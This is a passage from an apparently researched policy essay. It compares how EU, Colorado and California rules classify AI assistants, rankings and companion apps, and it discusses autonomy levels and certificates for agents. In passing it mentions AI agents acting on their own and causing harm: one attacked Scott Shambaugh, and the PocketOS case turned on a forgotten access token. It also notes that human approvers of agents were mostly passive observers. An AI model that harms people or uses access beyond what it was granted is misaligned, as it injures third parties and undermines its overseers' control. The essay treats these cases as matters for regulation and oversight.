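| EU AI Act | Not high-risk; must disclose that it is AI | High-risk | Not high-risk; must disclose that it is AI |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | No automated decision | Automated decision, if the employer draws strongly on it | No automated decision |
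| Colorado | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 243 | Exempt as a business tool | Not covered | Covered |

For the leave assistant and the score, perceived agency doesn't match decision authority. An employee may well feel that the assistant is deciding something because it writes "I've checked and you have nine days left", while applicants get no impression of the score at all. A regulator who used perceived agency to choose which products to inspect would therefore inspect the assistant and miss the score.

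Small changes could move either chat product into a different legal category. Annex III also lists systems that make decisions about the terms of people's employment, so an assistant with the power to refuse leave might become high-risk even if its tone stayed the same. The companion app would change category if it inferred users' emotions from their voices, because emotion recognition based on biometric data is high-risk outside workplaces and schools. The European Commission treats reading emotions from a face or from typing rhythm as biometric, but not reading them from typed words. The Act bans biometric emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so it would generally be illegal in the leave assistant.

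### Can companies be trusted to assess their own influence?

An obvious weakness of tests of influence is that companies apply them to their own products. In the EU, the developer decides whether Article 6(3) exempts its system. It must document its reasons and register the system in a public database. Authorities can demand the assessment and fine companies that misclassify systems to avoid the rules. But since the 2026 amendments, the public entry no longer has to summarize why the system qualifies, so outsiders can see which condition a company relies on but not its reasoning.

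Colorado's enforcement looks limited. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before suing. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work needs two fifths of a full-time post. But the attorney general may issue rules with presumptions and objective signs of material influence, which would leave companies less room to judge for themselves.

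An outsider could also measure a ranking's influence. How often people agree with a score is poor evidence of this, as it is with approvals in Claude Code. It would be better to take 20 of the 360 applications that the recruiter never opened and mix them, without scores, into the pile she reads. If she wanted to interview two of them, the same rate would mean about 36 suitable people among the 360. A real test would need a bigger sample, since two out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 32%. It would still take a recruiter only a day or two, and a regulator could require it from any company that says its ranking hardly matters.

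### When appearance is the right test

Classifying companions by appearance is easier to defend than the conflict in the table suggests. Allan Brooks was harmed by three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, which had no power over his money, job or legal rights. A law that covered only decisions would not have applied. If the danger is attachment or delusion, then warmth, memory and persistence contribute to the harm, and it is reasonable to classify products by them.

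SB 243 also defines the products it covers partly by whether they can sustain a relationship over time, which is a better criterion than a name or a voice. In the month-long study of the companion Day, memory of earlier chats was the strongest cue of agency. In the six-country experiment, a name, an emoji and an informal style had modest effects.

It is hard to say which products count as companions. Feng and colleagues classified twelve programs by their stated purpose and found Letta Code borderline because its documentation presented it as both a companion and an assistant. They also note that people turn general-purpose models into companions by adding a persona and a memory. OpenAI can hardly claim that ChatGPT is used only for customer service or research, so ChatGPT may well meet SB 243's definition, but a company selling an "assistant" with the same features could dispute for a long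 time whether the definition applies. It is also unclear who the operator would be if a woman runs a companion on her own computer using a rented model.

Once a product falls into a legal category, its appearance is a poor guide to the settings that matter. Compan ​ion programs that sound alike can differ in small decisions, such as whether the program may message a silent user and whether it stops when the user refuses. A sensible law could use human-likeness to choose which products to inspect, and then have inspectors check who controls when a product contacts users, what it remembers and how it handles refusals.

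### Rating autonomy separately from capability

None of these laws deals well with agents that act independently outside the listed areas and are not designed for companionship, such as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh and the one at PocketOS. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a possible remedy. It argues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from an agent's capabilities, and defines five levels by the role left to the user.

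| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences or expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only about risky or specified actions, or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The user watches and can stop the agent |

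They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. Certifying autonomy separately from capability is sound. Claude Code can run the same model with or without an approval prompt before each action, so a test of the model's programming ability would not show how much it may do on its own. Certificates could also cover agents that lists of dangerous uses did not anticipate.

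But the levels describe a user's formal role. Anthropic's testers would count as approvers, although most were observers in practice. A certificate would be more informative if it included how often users in that role catch planted errors.

The levels also concern the user, who may not be the person at risk. The recruiter who uses the applicant score might qualify as an operator, since she starts each run and picks the interviewees, but the applicants have no role. A low autonomy rating would reflect the recruiter's control rather than the risk to applicants, which is a good reason to keep the EU's list of uses and Colorado's test of influence alongside any rating.

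A single rating for a whole product would also be too coarse. OpenAI's dots need approval for each purchase but, if the user allows it, can read information in connected apps without asking, so they operate at different levels for different actions. Rating each important action separately, based on access rights rather than the developer's description, would be more useful. At PocketOS, checking access rights could have revealed how much the forgotten token allowed.
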